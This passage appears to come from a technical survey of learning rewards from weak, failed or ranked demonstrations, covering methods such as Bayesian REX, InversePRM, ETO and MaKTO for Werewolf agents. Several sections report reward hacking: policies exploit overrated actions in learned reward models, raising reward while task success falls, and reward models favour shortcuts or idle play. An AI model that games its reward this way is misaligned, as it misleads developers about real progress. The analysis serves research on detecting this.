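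They tested it on 100 random six-by-six grid worlds. The hidden reward was a weighted sum of four features scattered over the squares. The weak players were random walkers, and the researchers ranked their 20-step walks by true reward. The table shows the average policy loss, which is how much less reward the learned policy collects than the best possible one. No policy in these worlds could collect a reward of more than 10. The "inverse RL" rows use an older method that assumes every demonstrator plays almost perfectly.

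| Demonstrations and method | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks, fully ranked, Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Random walks, inverse RL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Optimal play preferred to random walks, Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Optimal play, inverse RL | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

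Twenty ranked random walks were as useful as twenty optimal demonstrations, but the same walks were almost useless to the older method, which treated them as examples of good play.

The researchers then gave a different inverse-reinforcement-learning method only "good" and "bad" labels for the twenty random walks. The loss was 0.84 when they labelled the best and worst 10%, 1.12 when they labelled the best and worst 5% or 25%, and 2.11 when they split the walks into two halves. With the full ranking, the loss was 0.006.

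Labelling walks only as good or bad loses the order within each group. A full ranking of twenty walks contains 190 comparisons, but a split into halves keeps only the 100 between a good walk and a bad one. The cut-off is also hard to choose, because labelling only the extremes leaves two or four examples, while splitting the walks in half labels a slightly above-average random walk "good".

But this comparison exaggerates the harm from coarse labels, because the researchers changed the algorithm along with the labels. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a "good" player nearly always chose well, which isn't true of even a lucky random walk. The table's third row is a fairer guide because it uses Bayesian REX with only two levels, optimal play and random walks. With twenty demonstrations, the loss was 0.034, which is about six times the loss from a full ranking but 1/25 of the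 lowest loss with "good" and "bad" labels. With two or five demonstrations, the two-level labels did far better than a ranking of random walks. They stopped improving at 0.034, perhaps because they don't distinguish better mediocre play from worse.

Results from a 6×6 grid world are weak evidence about language agents. The grid world's reward consists of four numbers, and the algorithm is given the features that matter. A few random walks cover much of the grid, and the ranking contains no errors. A reward model for Werewolf has to learn which features of a speech matter, and it would learn very little about the game from random text.

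### Training a policy to avoid failures

Other methods need no ranking and treat failed demonstrations as behaviour to avoid. In *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) point out that people who learn by trial and error produce failures anyway, and that failing on purpose is sometimes easier than succeeding. They extend a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy whose averages on chosen features, such as a robot's distance from the nearest person, match those of the successful demonstrations. Their version also favours policies whose averages differ from those of the failed demonstrations.

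A failed run usually shares many features with a successful one, so imitating successes can conflict with avoiding failures. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues explain in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) that the method developed by Shiarlis and colleagues deals with the successful demonstrations first and gives the failures more weight later. On simulated and real robot data, Shiarlis and colleagues found that it learned faster and generalised better than the standard method, especially when they had few successful demonstrations. However, a person must choose the features in advance, which would be difficult for conversation.

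More recent studies apply the idea to offline training, where the policy learns from recorded data and can't make new attempts. *UNIQ* (2024) gives the example of medical records that include treatments with bad outcomes. It makes the policy as different as possible from the undesired demonstrations, using other, unlabelled data as well, whereas most imitation methods make the policy as similar as possible to an expert. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) trains a policy to match expert demonstrations and avoid undesirable ones. It notes that the avoidance term can make the objective non-convex, so training can get stuck at a poor solution. Shiarlis and colleagues had designed their objective to avoid this problem.

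Failed attempts can also supply the reward directly. In *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) trained a discriminator that rewards an agent for behaving differently from failed attempts. They designed the method for tasks where the environment rarely gives a reward, and the agent performed about as well as agents trained with existing methods.

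An agent can avoid the behavior in failed demonstrations and still not succeed. For example, a delivery robot that never moves does nothing that resembles the recorded collisions, but it also makes no deliveries. Methods that learn from failures therefore also need information about success, such as expert demonstrations or a reward from the environment. A reward model trained on strong and weak play gets this information from the strong players' actions.

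### Keeping the good parts of weak play

Weak players' good actions can also serve as positive examples. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) gave some actions a confidence score, the probability that an optimal player produced them. They argue that such scores are easier to obtain than expert play, because a basketball fan can recognise a good move without being able to make it.

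In one study, the demonstrations came in equal parts from an optimal policy and two partly trained ones. Only 20% had confidence scores, which came from a classifier used in place of a human judge. One of the study's methods trains a second classifier to estimate the missing scores, then imitates every action, weighting each by its score divided by one third, the optimal policy's share of the data. An action with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.3.

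The confidence score is essentially the output of a discriminator that separates strong play from weak play. Here it reduces the influence of bad actions but does not train the policy to avoid any action, and a weak player's good action can still receive a high weight.

A second method keeps the weak play in the data but cancels its effect. A discriminator compares the original mixture of strong and weak play with a mixture in which the learning agent's actions replace the strong player's. Because the weak play is the same in both, the mixtures match only when the agent acts like the strong player. In four simulated tasks, this method produced policies close to optimal, and both methods did much better than GAIL trained on the whole mixture without scores. But a third of the data was optimal, which is more than many developers will have.

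*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) presents a later method that learns the confidence scores during training by checking how good the resulting policy is. The method still requires demonstrations that contain some useful knowledge, and the paper leaves data with more failures for future work.

The clearest evidence that less skilled people's actions can be worth copying comes from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (robomimic), by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021). Six people, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, each recorded 50 demonstrations by controlling a robot arm remotely. The researchers used behaviour cloning, which trains a model to imitate demonstrations, on different combinations of these recordings, so none of the weak demonstrations served as negative examples.

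One task was to place a square nut on a rod. A policy with a memory of earlier observations succeeded 66% of the time after training on the two experienced operators' 100 demonstrations, and 39% after training on the inexperienced operators' 100. Training on all 200 raised its success rate to 73%. A simpler policy without memory fell from 59% to 47% when the researchers added the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the experienced operators'.

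The combined dataset was twice as large, which may explain the improvement. In a separate experiment, the policy with memory succeeded 84% of the time after training on 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator, so good data was still better when the amount was equal. The weaker operators were worse partly because they took longer to complete the tasks.

### Whether faulty behaviour reveals a goal

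Any method that infers a reward from poor play assumes that the play reveals what the player was trying to do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that behaviour alone can't establish what a player was trying to do. The paper describes a player as a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Observers see only the actions, and many combinations of reward and planner produce the same actions.

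The weak Seer who keeps quiet about Player 5 may want the village to win but play badly, may want the werewolves to win and play well, or may have no particular goal and stay silent out of habit. Each explanation can be extended to fit everything the Seer does, so more recordings of the same kind won't show which one is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit a player's actions equally well also fails. "The player just acts this way" is hardly more complicated than a description of the actions. The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to describe both the player's goal and the player's particular biases. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the player's goals or faults that do not come from the behaviour.

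In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases by altering the equation that a rational planner uses to value its actions. An observer with the correct model of a bias could learn more about the reward from a person with that bias than from a perfectly rational one.

A perfectly rational player always chooses the better of two moves, so its choices don't show how much better that move is. Suppose instead that a player chooses the better move with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in value between the moves. If the player chooses the better move 60% of the time, d is 0.41, and if 95% of the time, d is 2.94. We can therefore estimate how much the choice matters from how often the player makes mistakes, but we need a correct model of those mistakes. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematic bias as random error could produce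 worse results than ignoring the behaviour altogether.

Rankings and strength labels supply part of the outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. If the developer knows that winning is the goal and that villages with strong Seers win more often, the possibility that the silent Seer is playing well no longer matters. The developer can train the reward model without knowing what the weak player wanted. Brown and colleagues make a similar case for D-REX, arguing that rankings rule out many rewards that the demonstrations alone would allow, including one that is zero everywhere. They calculate that seven random constraints on the reward would rule out 99% of the possibilities. Real comparisons between players are less informative because they are not random and many of them provide the same information.

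### When poor demonstrations helped

Labels were often good enough if most of them were right. Brown and colleagues deliberately put some of T-REX's demonstrations for Hopper in the wrong order, and performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were wrong. They also paid crowd workers to watch pairs of Atari games and choose the better one. The workers' majority choices agreed with the true scores on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It succeeded in Beam Rider, where 63% of the workers' choices were right, but scored almost nothing in Enduro, where 59% were.

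The weak play also had to include the mistakes that a trained policy might exploit. In Seaquest, a policy that does nothing survives for a long time and scores no points. Brown and colleagues found that Bayesian REX predicted a very high return for this policy, probably because longer games in the demonstrations were usually better. Adding one ranked recording of idle play corrected the prediction. In Breakout, the idle policy had a predicted return of 41.2, compared with 13.9 for the best of four partly trained agents. After the researchers added an idle game as the worst demonstration and a very good game as the best, the idle policy's predicted return fell to −5.0.

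In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) report the same weakness in three leading reward models for robots, which developers had trained mostly on successful behaviour. All three gave high scores to unsafe actions, clumsy execution and shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task. Adding even a modest number of real examples of bad behaviour to the training data brought the scores closer to human judgements.

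Failed demonstrations can help a model score situations, but training a policy to copy them often hurts it. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a robot's collisions only to estimate how dangerous situations are, and trains the policy to imitate only successful runs. This reduced collisions without lowering the success rate, whereas mixing failures into policy training often made the policy worse. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) also separates successes from failures, by giving each demonstration its own learned parameter that captures how the two differ.

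Results from low-skilled artificial agents may not apply to low-skilled people. Mandlekar and colleagues compared behaviour cloning, which copies both successful and failed attempts, with BCQ, an offline reinforcement-learning method that uses rewards to tell good actions from bad ones. The task was to move a drink can with a robot. With data from partly trained agents of mixed quality, BCQ succeeded 75% of the time and behaviour cloning 65%. With data from six people of mixed ability, BCQ succeeded 63% of the time and behaviour cloning 86%. Even when the data included one successful and one failed human attempt from every starting position, BCQ succeeded only 45% of the time, compared with 64% for behaviour cloning. They note that people's actions can depend on things the current observation doesn't show, such as what they tried a moment earlier. A model given only the current observation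 may therefore misjudge why an action worked or failed.

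## Language agents trained against weaker play

A language agent can serve as its own weak player, as in InversePRM, where the labels depend only on who acted. Other methods for language agents also check whether an attempt succeeded or whether a step made sense, and some of their results depend heavily on that check.

### InversePRM: expert steps against the learner's own

Choudhury tested InversePRM in the household game ALFWorld. The expert was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with feedback from GPT-4o, that completed 91.0% of the test tasks. The learner was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that started at 64.9%. Each round of training has three stages:

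1. The learner attempts the training tasks, and its steps go into a pool of negative examples. The expert's 10,000 trajectories supply the positive examples.
2. A process reward model learns to tell the two groups of steps apart.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the learner's high-scoring actions more probable, with a penalty for drifting from the previous round's policy.

The third stage uses an online form of DPO. The learner generates two responses in the same position, the reward model ranks them, and training makes the higher-ranked one more likely relative to the other.

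The second stage has a complication. The score Q(s, a) should estimate all the reward the learner will collect from this step onwards, but the expert and learner labels apply to single steps. Choudhury therefore classifies the difference between two successive scores:

Δ = Q(s, a) − γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the position that follows the action, a′ is the next action, and γ is the discount factor. If Q is the total reward from now on, Δ is the part that this one step contributes. The loss is:

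- −log σ(Δ), if the expert took the step
- −log(1 − σ(Δ)), if the learner took it

The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, but its text describes this ordinary classification. If γ is 1, the current step scores 2.0 and the next scores 1.5, then Δ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.47 for an expert step and 0.97 for a learner step.

The next action a′ always comes from the latest version of the learner, even when the step came from the expert. Q is meant to estimate how well this learner will do from that point on, and using the expert's next action would make it estimate how well a better player would do.

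Using differences also changes how the reward model scores recoveries. In the ideal case, Δ is the log ratio of how often the expert, relative to the learner, reaches a position and takes a given action there, and Q adds up these ratios over the rest of the attempt. In the earlier shopping example, leaving the wrong product page had a log ratio of −0.80 because strong players rarely need to do it. Its Q would be higher because the later steps on the right page add positive amounts.

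### Why the negative pool grows each round

After the first round, the learner no longer acts like the player whose steps trained the reward model. Suppose it used to pick up the wrong object, and now picks up the right one but carries it back and forth between two rooms. The first pool has few examples of this mistake, so the reward model's score for it is unreliable. More training against the same reward could make the mistake more common. Choudhury therefore records the new version of the learner and retrains the reward model before each further round.

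Steps from earlier versions of the learner stay in the pool. If the pool held only the newest version's steps, then once the learner stopped picking up the wrong object, the pool would contain hardly any examples of that mistake. The retrained reward model might then stop penalising it, and the learner could start making it again.

As the learner improves, a growing share of its steps used as negative examples are sound, but the expert's matching steps offset them. If the pool held only steps from a learner that played exactly like the expert, the ideal Δ would be zero everywhere and the learner could learn nothing more from the reward model.

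### Results in ALFWorld

Choudhury compared InversePRM with behaviour cloning and AgentPRM. Behaviour cloning on the same expert demonstrations reached 63.4%. AgentPRM, which needs no expert, scores a step by averaging the final results of all recorded attempts that included it, so its labels depend on success rather than on who acted.

| Method | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
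| InversePRM | 64.9% | 82.8% | 86.6% |
| AgentPRM | 64.9% | 73.9% | 85.8% |

The test set had 134 tasks. After one round, InversePRM completed 26 more tasks than cloning and 12 more than AgentPRM. After two rounds, it led AgentPRM by one task. AgentPRM completed 88.1% of the tasks after a third round.

Choudhury attributes the gain over cloning to practice. A cloned agent struggles once it leaves the expert's path, while the InversePRM learner acts in the game and learns to correct its mistakes. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the negative examples, because only the InversePRM learner practised.

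AgentPRM is the fairer comparison because its agent did practise, but it had no expert data. Such data can help even when it supplies no labels. When Choudhury kept AgentPRM's reward model but took half of the training positions from the expert's attempts, first-round success rose from 73.9% to 82%, almost the same as InversePRM's 82.8%. InversePRM's early lead may therefore come more from the information in the demonstrations than from labelling steps by player. The paper gives AgentPRM's number of attempts as 10,000 per round in one place and 70,000 in another, so it is unclear how much practice InversePRM saves.

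The reward model was much more useful for training the learner than for selecting its actions. When it chose the best of up to 32 candidate actions from the original learner, success rose only from 64.9% to 69.0%. Success reached 88.0% when the candidates came instead from the learner already trained with the reward model. The original learner's candidates probably often included no good action.

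The learner still did worse than the expert on the 17 tasks that involved moving two objects. It succeeded 6 times both before and after the first round and 11 times after the second, while the expert succeeded 16 times.

### Success can fall while the reward rises

Choudhury also found that training too long against a learned reward can undo the gains. In one AgentPRM run, where the reward model had learned from 10,000 attempts, success fell from 82% to 70% after about 400 training steps. The average reward on validation tasks kept rising because the policy had found actions that the reward model overrated.

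Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree about such actions. But all of their scores kept rising too, and the decline was visible only in the number of completed tasks.

This result comes from labels based on success, but InversePRM optimises its reward in the same way and so carries the same risk. The risk may be harder to manage with InversePRM, because the method is meant for tasks whose outcomes can't be scored automatically. If the reward rose, a developer would have to pay people to check whether the agent was getting better.

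In another AgentPRM run with 10,000 attempts, success dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury stabilised training by using a mediocre reference policy, which succeeded 65% of the time. Half of each step's score came from AgentPRM's usual estimate and half from how much the step improved on the reference policy's expected result. With this score, success reached 82%. The reference policy's attempts provided a baseline, and nobody had to label its actions as bad.

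### ETO: failed attempts paired with expert ones

ETO, short for exploration-based trajectory optimization, applies DPO to pairs of whole trajectories. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on expert trajectories by behaviour cloning. The model then attempted each training task once, and the researchers paired its attempt with the expert's. They labelled the attempt with the higher reward as preferred and dropped pairs with equal rewards. The "weak player" is again the agent itself, but its attempt is the negative example only when it earns a lower reward than the expert's.

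The DPO loss for each pair is:

−log σ( β × [ log( π(e_w) / π_ref(e_w) ) − log( π(e_l) / π_ref(e_l) ) ] )

Here e_w is the better trajectory, e_l is the worse one, π is the policy being trained, and π_ref is the policy at the start of the round. Each inner logarithm measures how much more probable training has made a trajectory. Both are zero at first, which gives a loss of 0.69. If β is 0.1, making the better trajectory 20 times more probable and the worse one 20 times less probable lowers the loss to 0.44.

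A trajectory's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its steps, so ETO's loss lowers the probability of every step in a failed attempt, including the good ones. If the failed and expert attempts begin with identical steps, those steps cancel out. But an agent's steps include written reasoning, which will rarely match the expert's word for word. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats the agent as wrong from its first action, though it may have gone wrong only halfway through.

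The table shows average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100. ScienceWorld is a text game of school science experiments. Its "new" tasks differ from the training tasks in important ways, such as boiling lead when the agent has practised boiling water. The middle column shows the rewards for an agent that practised and was then trained to imitate its own successes along with the expert's.

| Test tasks | Cloning the expert | Cloning the expert and own successes | ETO |
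|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 67.4 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 53.0 | 54.3 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 60.0 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.4 |

Comparing ETO with the agent in the middle column gives better evidence for the value of failures than InversePRM's comparison with cloning, because both agents practised and had the expert's demonstrations, but only ETO learned from the failed attempts. ETO led by 2.2 to 10.7 points.

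The gains didn't last with further training. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, ETO improved for two rounds and declined from the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second the agent was worse than the cloned agent. ETO collects new failures in every round, as InversePRM does, so refreshing the negative examples isn't enough to prevent the decline. Song and colleagues blame overfitting, because the expert trajectories and training tasks stay the same.

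The researchers also tried pairing single steps. The agent followed the expert's trajectory up to some point and then chose the next action itself, and they used the final reward to judge whether that action was good or bad. With the original training settings, the average WebShop reward fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for drift raised it to 62.8, slightly below plain cloning. They suspect that the final reward was too inaccurate a measure of a single action.

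ETO also depended on starting with a competent agent. Before any cloning, Llama 2 averaged 17.9 on WebShop. Training it on pairs of its own attempts, with the worse attempt in each pair as the negative example, lowered this to 12.5. Cloning its own best attempts instead raised the average to 48.4, and ETO after that raised it to 51.2.

### MaKTO: labelling each step in Werewolf

Unlike either of these methods, MaKTO, which Ye and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, evaluates each step in Werewolf by whether it makes sense in the game. They first trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, to imitate human experts' play. They then ran games with randomly assigned roles among a mixed group of models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

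The games produced 12,000 responses labelled "desirable" and 8,000 labelled "unacceptable". Ye and colleagues chose the labels in three ways:

- **Rules for night actions and votes.** It is unacceptable for the Guard, who protects one player each night, to protect a werewolf, or for a villager to abstain from voting.
- **Other players' votes.** A Seer's speech is unacceptable if more than half of the villagers then vote against the Seer, and desirable if none do.
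- **A language model's check.** A speech is unacceptable if it contradicts the known facts of the game.

An unacceptable label therefore depends on the step and its immediate consequences, and not on the player or the final result.

These labels are still imperfect. A Seer who finds a werewolf on the first night gets a desirable label, although the choice was mostly luck. In the earlier example, the weak Seer who kept quiet about Player 5 might also do well under the voting rule, because villagers have little reason to vote against a Seer who says nothing. The Seer's vote for Player 3 would be labeled unacceptable if Player 3 was a villager and left the game.

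MaKTO trains the policy with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which doesn't need pairs of responses to the same situation. This suits Werewolf, where such pairs are rare. Let r be the log of how much more probable training has made a response, and z the policy's average drift from its starting point. The loss for one response is:

- 0.7 × (1 − σ(β(r − z))), if it is desirable
- 1.0 × (1 − σ(β(z − r))), if it is unacceptable

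Desirable responses have to gain more probability than the average drift, and unacceptable ones have to gain less. Weights of 0.7 for the 12,000 desirable responses and 1.0 for the 8,000 unacceptable ones give the two groups about the same total influence.

The researchers then played the models against one another, with one model controlling all six villagers and the other all three werewolves. In 100 games per pairing, the larger MaKTO model won 65% against GPT-4o, 62% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 58% against the cloned model it had started from. It averaged 61%, compared with 54.6% for the cloned model. It also won 12 of 20 games against experienced human players, but 20 games are too few to show that it was better.

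MaKTO's advantage was smaller when a new role, the Hunter, replaced the Guard. Its average win rate was 56.3%, compared with 56.0% for GPT-4o and 50.7% for the cloned model, and it lost slightly more often than it won against GPT-4o.

In further tests with the 14-billion-parameter model, Ye and colleagues labelled every step by the winning side as desirable and every step by the losing side as unacceptable. The resulting model won 45.8% of its games on average, less than both the model trained with step labels (54.5%) and the cloned model, which used no negative examples (49.6%). Ye and colleagues explain that the model learned poor actions from games it won and avoided good ones from games it lost.

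ETO also labels by result and improved on cloning, so the two findings seem to conflict. The difference may come from the tasks. In WebShop, one agent takes about five steps per attempt, and the reward depends closely on the agent's actions. A Werewolf result depends on nine players, some of whom are lying, so it is much weaker evidence about any one step.

The choice of players used in training also mattered. In a second comparison, MaKTO had an average win rate of 53.4%, while a version that had practised only against copies of itself averaged 48.3%. This was slightly below the cloned model's 49.9%. The self-trained version did well against the cloned model but won 44% of its games against GPT-4o, compared with MaKTO's 63%.

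The lowest average in that comparison, 37.4%, came when the labelled responses were taken only from the human experts' recorded games, with no new play by models. Ye and colleagues conclude that interactive play is important, but there are other possible explanations. The recordings contain only about 10,300 speeches, actions and votes, about half as many examples as MaKTO used. The model had also just learned to imitate the experts' games, so the new training probably taught it to avoid some of the same responses.

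### Rewards for reasoning

Researchers have used similar methods on written reasoning, where a model solves a problem in one long answer and each word or short passage counts as a step. These tasks are simpler than an agent's because nothing outside the model responds to its steps. They also have correct answers, so researchers can easily check whether training a model to distinguish an expert's output from a learner's has produced a useful reward.

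Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that labelling all expert solutions good and all learner solutions bad teaches a reward model to recognise style. Their method, R-AIRL, makes two changes to the labels:

- If the learner's final answer matches the expert's, its solution counts as a positive example.
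- Expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus, count as negative examples.

Both changes make the writing similar on the two sides of the comparison. The researchers tested them by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved 31% of the problems without the answer check and 56% with it. Adding the deliberate errors left accuracy at 56% to 58% but made the reward better at choosing among the model's solutions.

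In the main experiments, R-AIRL beat behaviour cloning in seven of nine combinations of model and task. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 85.8% of the problems after R-AIRL and 70.1% after cloning. But the count of seven uses the best of three R-AIRL versions in each combination, which favours R-AIRL. The versions differed in how often the reward model scored the text. Scoring every token sometimes gave very poor results, and the same Qwen2.5 model solved only 38.4% of the problems with that version. Training directly on the correct answers, where they were available, beat R-AIRL in every combination.

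Fanconi and colleagues also saw the learned reward rise without a lasting gain in accuracy, most often when the reward model scored the text densely. They keep a pool of old and new examples for the same reason as Choudhury, but it holds only the 50 most recent batches.

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in distinguishing the learner's solutions from bad ones. It treats only the learner's failed solutions as negative examples and groups its correct ones with the expert's. The expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supplied four solutions to each of 7,000 maths and 7,000 coding problems. The method gives a failed solution more weight when the reward model currently scores it highly and the policy rarely produces it, so training concentrates on the failures that the reward model overrates.

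The table gives average accuracy for two small Qwen models. "Correct answers only" means reinforcement learning without expert solutions or a learned reward. rePIRL also uses the correct answers and adds the learned reward, weighted at 5% or 10% relative to them.

| Model and task | Cloning | Correct answers only | rePIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, maths | 20.6 | 31.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, coding | 21.4 | 24.1 | 27.7 |
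| Qwen3-4B, maths | 25.7 | 38.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 31.5 | 35.5 | 39.8 |

The gain from the learned reward is modest and partly depends on how the researchers measured it. The table uses each model's most probable answer. When they averaged over 16 sampled answers instead, rePIRL led in maths by 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger.

When Wu and colleagues stopped adding the learner's correct solutions to the expert's, the smaller model's maths accuracy fell from 33.5 to 31.7, the same as with no learned reward. The learned reward therefore helped on that test only when the learner, the weaker player, got credit for its correct solutions.

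InversePRM worked without such credit. One likely reason is that its learner and expert differed less in style, because ALFWorld commands are short and follow fixed patterns, and the learner had already been fine-tuned for the task. Free-form Werewolf speeches leave much more room for stylistic differences.

### How far the results apply to weak human players

None of these experiments took its negative examples from weak human players. MaKTO's test on recorded human games is the closest case for a language agent, but those players were experts, the labels applied to single steps, and the result was poor. Chen, Shih and Wu's Go model learned to measure skill from weak human players' moves, but it scored board moves and needed random moves as extra negative examples.

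InversePRM's loss would work unchanged with beginners' steps in the negative pool, but two advantages of using the agent's own steps would disappear. First, the agent's own steps contain mistakes it really makes, while it may have already stopped making the beginners' mistakes. If beginners make an error in 10% of positions and the agent makes it in 0.1%, eliminating it changes one in a thousand of the agent's decisions. Second, the agent may also have faults that no person has, such as contradicting its own speech from the previous day, and the human records would contain few examples of those.

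InversePRM's other advantage is that it refreshes its pool of negative examples each round. Recordings of beginners stay the same while the agent changes, so a reward model trained only on them resembles InversePRM's first-round model with no later updates. A developer could restore the updates by adding the agent's own steps to the beginners' in each round, but would then need to check whether the human records added anything.

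Such a check would train the same cloned agent several times with the same expert demonstrations and the same amount of practice. One version would use beginners' steps as negative examples, another the agent's own steps, and a third both. If the platform's ratings are available, the public Werewolf recordings described earlier could supply the human play, because they include players of many skill levels. To be useful, the experiment would have to measure win rates against varied opponents, since a reward model can recognise beginners very well without helping the agent win.

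## When the reward model learns who acted instead of how well

InversePRM's expert and learner both wrote short, standard commands, so the discriminator could use little besides the choice of action to tell them apart. Most strong and weak players differ in more than skill. One group may write longer speeches, use different words and formatting, act faster or reach different positions. These differences are source cues, which help identify who produced an action but don't show how good it is. Training only rewards a discriminator for identifying the player, so it relies on whichever differences make that easiest, and the resulting reward model may score style instead of the quality of play.

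### Two speeches by the same agent

Suppose a developer collects morning speeches by Seers who have each learned that Player 5 is a werewolf. Strong Seers speak at length 90% of the time and weak Seers 20% of the time. Strong Seers name Player 5 in 75% of their speeches and weak Seers in 50%. Length makes no difference to the village, and within each group, long and short speeches name Player 5 equally often. An ideal discriminator then gives these scores:

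| Speech | Strong Seers | Weak Seers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, names Player 5 | 0.675 | 0.10 | 1.91 |
| Long, doesn't name Player 5 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Short, names Player 5 | 0.075 | 0.40 | −1.67 |
| Short, doesn't name Player 5 | 0.025 | 0.40 | −2.77 |

An agent playing the Seer now generates two candidate speeches. One is "I checked Player 5, who is a werewolf." The other discusses yesterday's votes for two paragraphs and never mentions the check. Best-of-N selection picks the second because the reward model scores it 0.81 and the first −1.67. Length was good evidence of who was speaking in the records, but the same policy wrote both of these speeches, so their lengths are not evidence of skill.

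The discriminator still does its own task well. It can identify the player 85% of the time from length alone and 62.5% of the time from content alone. Using both leaves the accuracy at 85%, because even a long speech that hides the result is more likely to have come from a strong Seer. A developer who looked only at accuracy couldn't tell whether the reward model had learned anything about content.

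If the two candidates were equally long, the ideal scores would favour naming Player 5 by 1.10. The scores therefore contain useful information, but a larger, irrelevant difference, such as one in length, can outweigh it.

### How easily a classifier recognises a language model

Language models are easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a reply. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Different sizes of the same model are harder to separate, but accuracy was still 63.1% to 85.5% on pairs of Qwen2.5 models.

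Removing obvious cues lowered accuracy only slightly. With four models of similar size, accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary replies, 93.0% when the researchers asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text. Accuracy barely fell when they shuffled the words of each reply, which means much of the difference between the models lies in which words they use. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the replies.

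Existing reward models seem to have learned such cues. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that their scores correlate with how typical a reply is of particular language models, and that this bias affects leading reward models about as much as an older, weaker one.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much one cue reveals when the stronger of two fixed models always supplies the preferred response. Let p_strong and p_weak be the shares of each model's responses that contain the cue. A classifier that sees only this cue identifies the preferred response with accuracy:

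1/2 + 1/2 × |p_strong − p_weak|

For the long speeches in the Werewolf example, this gives 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.7, or 85%. More data from the same two sources does not help, because the gap between them stays the same. The overall figure can also miss a cue. If the strong model uses headings in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the weak model does the reverse, headings look uninformative across the whole dataset, but within either subject their presence or absence identifies the preferred response 80% of the time.

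Curci and colleagues then used DPO to train models on pairs in which the response from a larger model was always labeled as better than the response from a smaller model in the same family, the "weak player" here. For one small model, OLMo2-1B, a dataset of responses from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Datasets made from fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The fixed pairs lacked both the variety of models and the judge, so this comparison can't separate their effects. However, adding more models without a judge made up part of the shortfall for most of the models they trained, so variety helps even without a judge.

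### Choosing the two sources: Inverse-RLignment

Sun and van der Schaar explained the problem for language models in 2024, when they introduced Inverse-RLignment. They compared four ways to choose the positive and negative examples for a reward model. The "fine-tuned model" in the table is the initial model after behaviour cloning on the expert's demonstrations.

| Positive examples | Negative examples | Difference in source |
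|---|---|---|
| Expert's demonstrations | Initial model's replies | High |
| Expert's demonstrations | Fine-tuned model's replies | Higher |
| Fine-tuned model's replies | Initial model's replies | Low |
| Replies that annotators preferred | Replies that annotators rejected, from the same model | None |

The expert was GPT-4, and the trained models were the much smaller GPT-2 and Gemma 2B. A discriminator that compares GPT-4's replies with GPT-2's can tell them apart by the verbs GPT-4 uses most often and the way it lays out an answer. Fine-tuning the small model first makes this problem worse if GPT-4 still supplies the positive examples, because the two models' replies are then closer in quality and a larger share of the remaining differences is incidental.

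Sun and van der Schaar preferred to compare the fine-tuned model with the initial one, which is then the "weak player". Both are versions of the same model, so the discriminator mostly learns what fine-tuning changed. This choice also suited their purpose, because they used the reward model to select among the fine-tuned model's replies.

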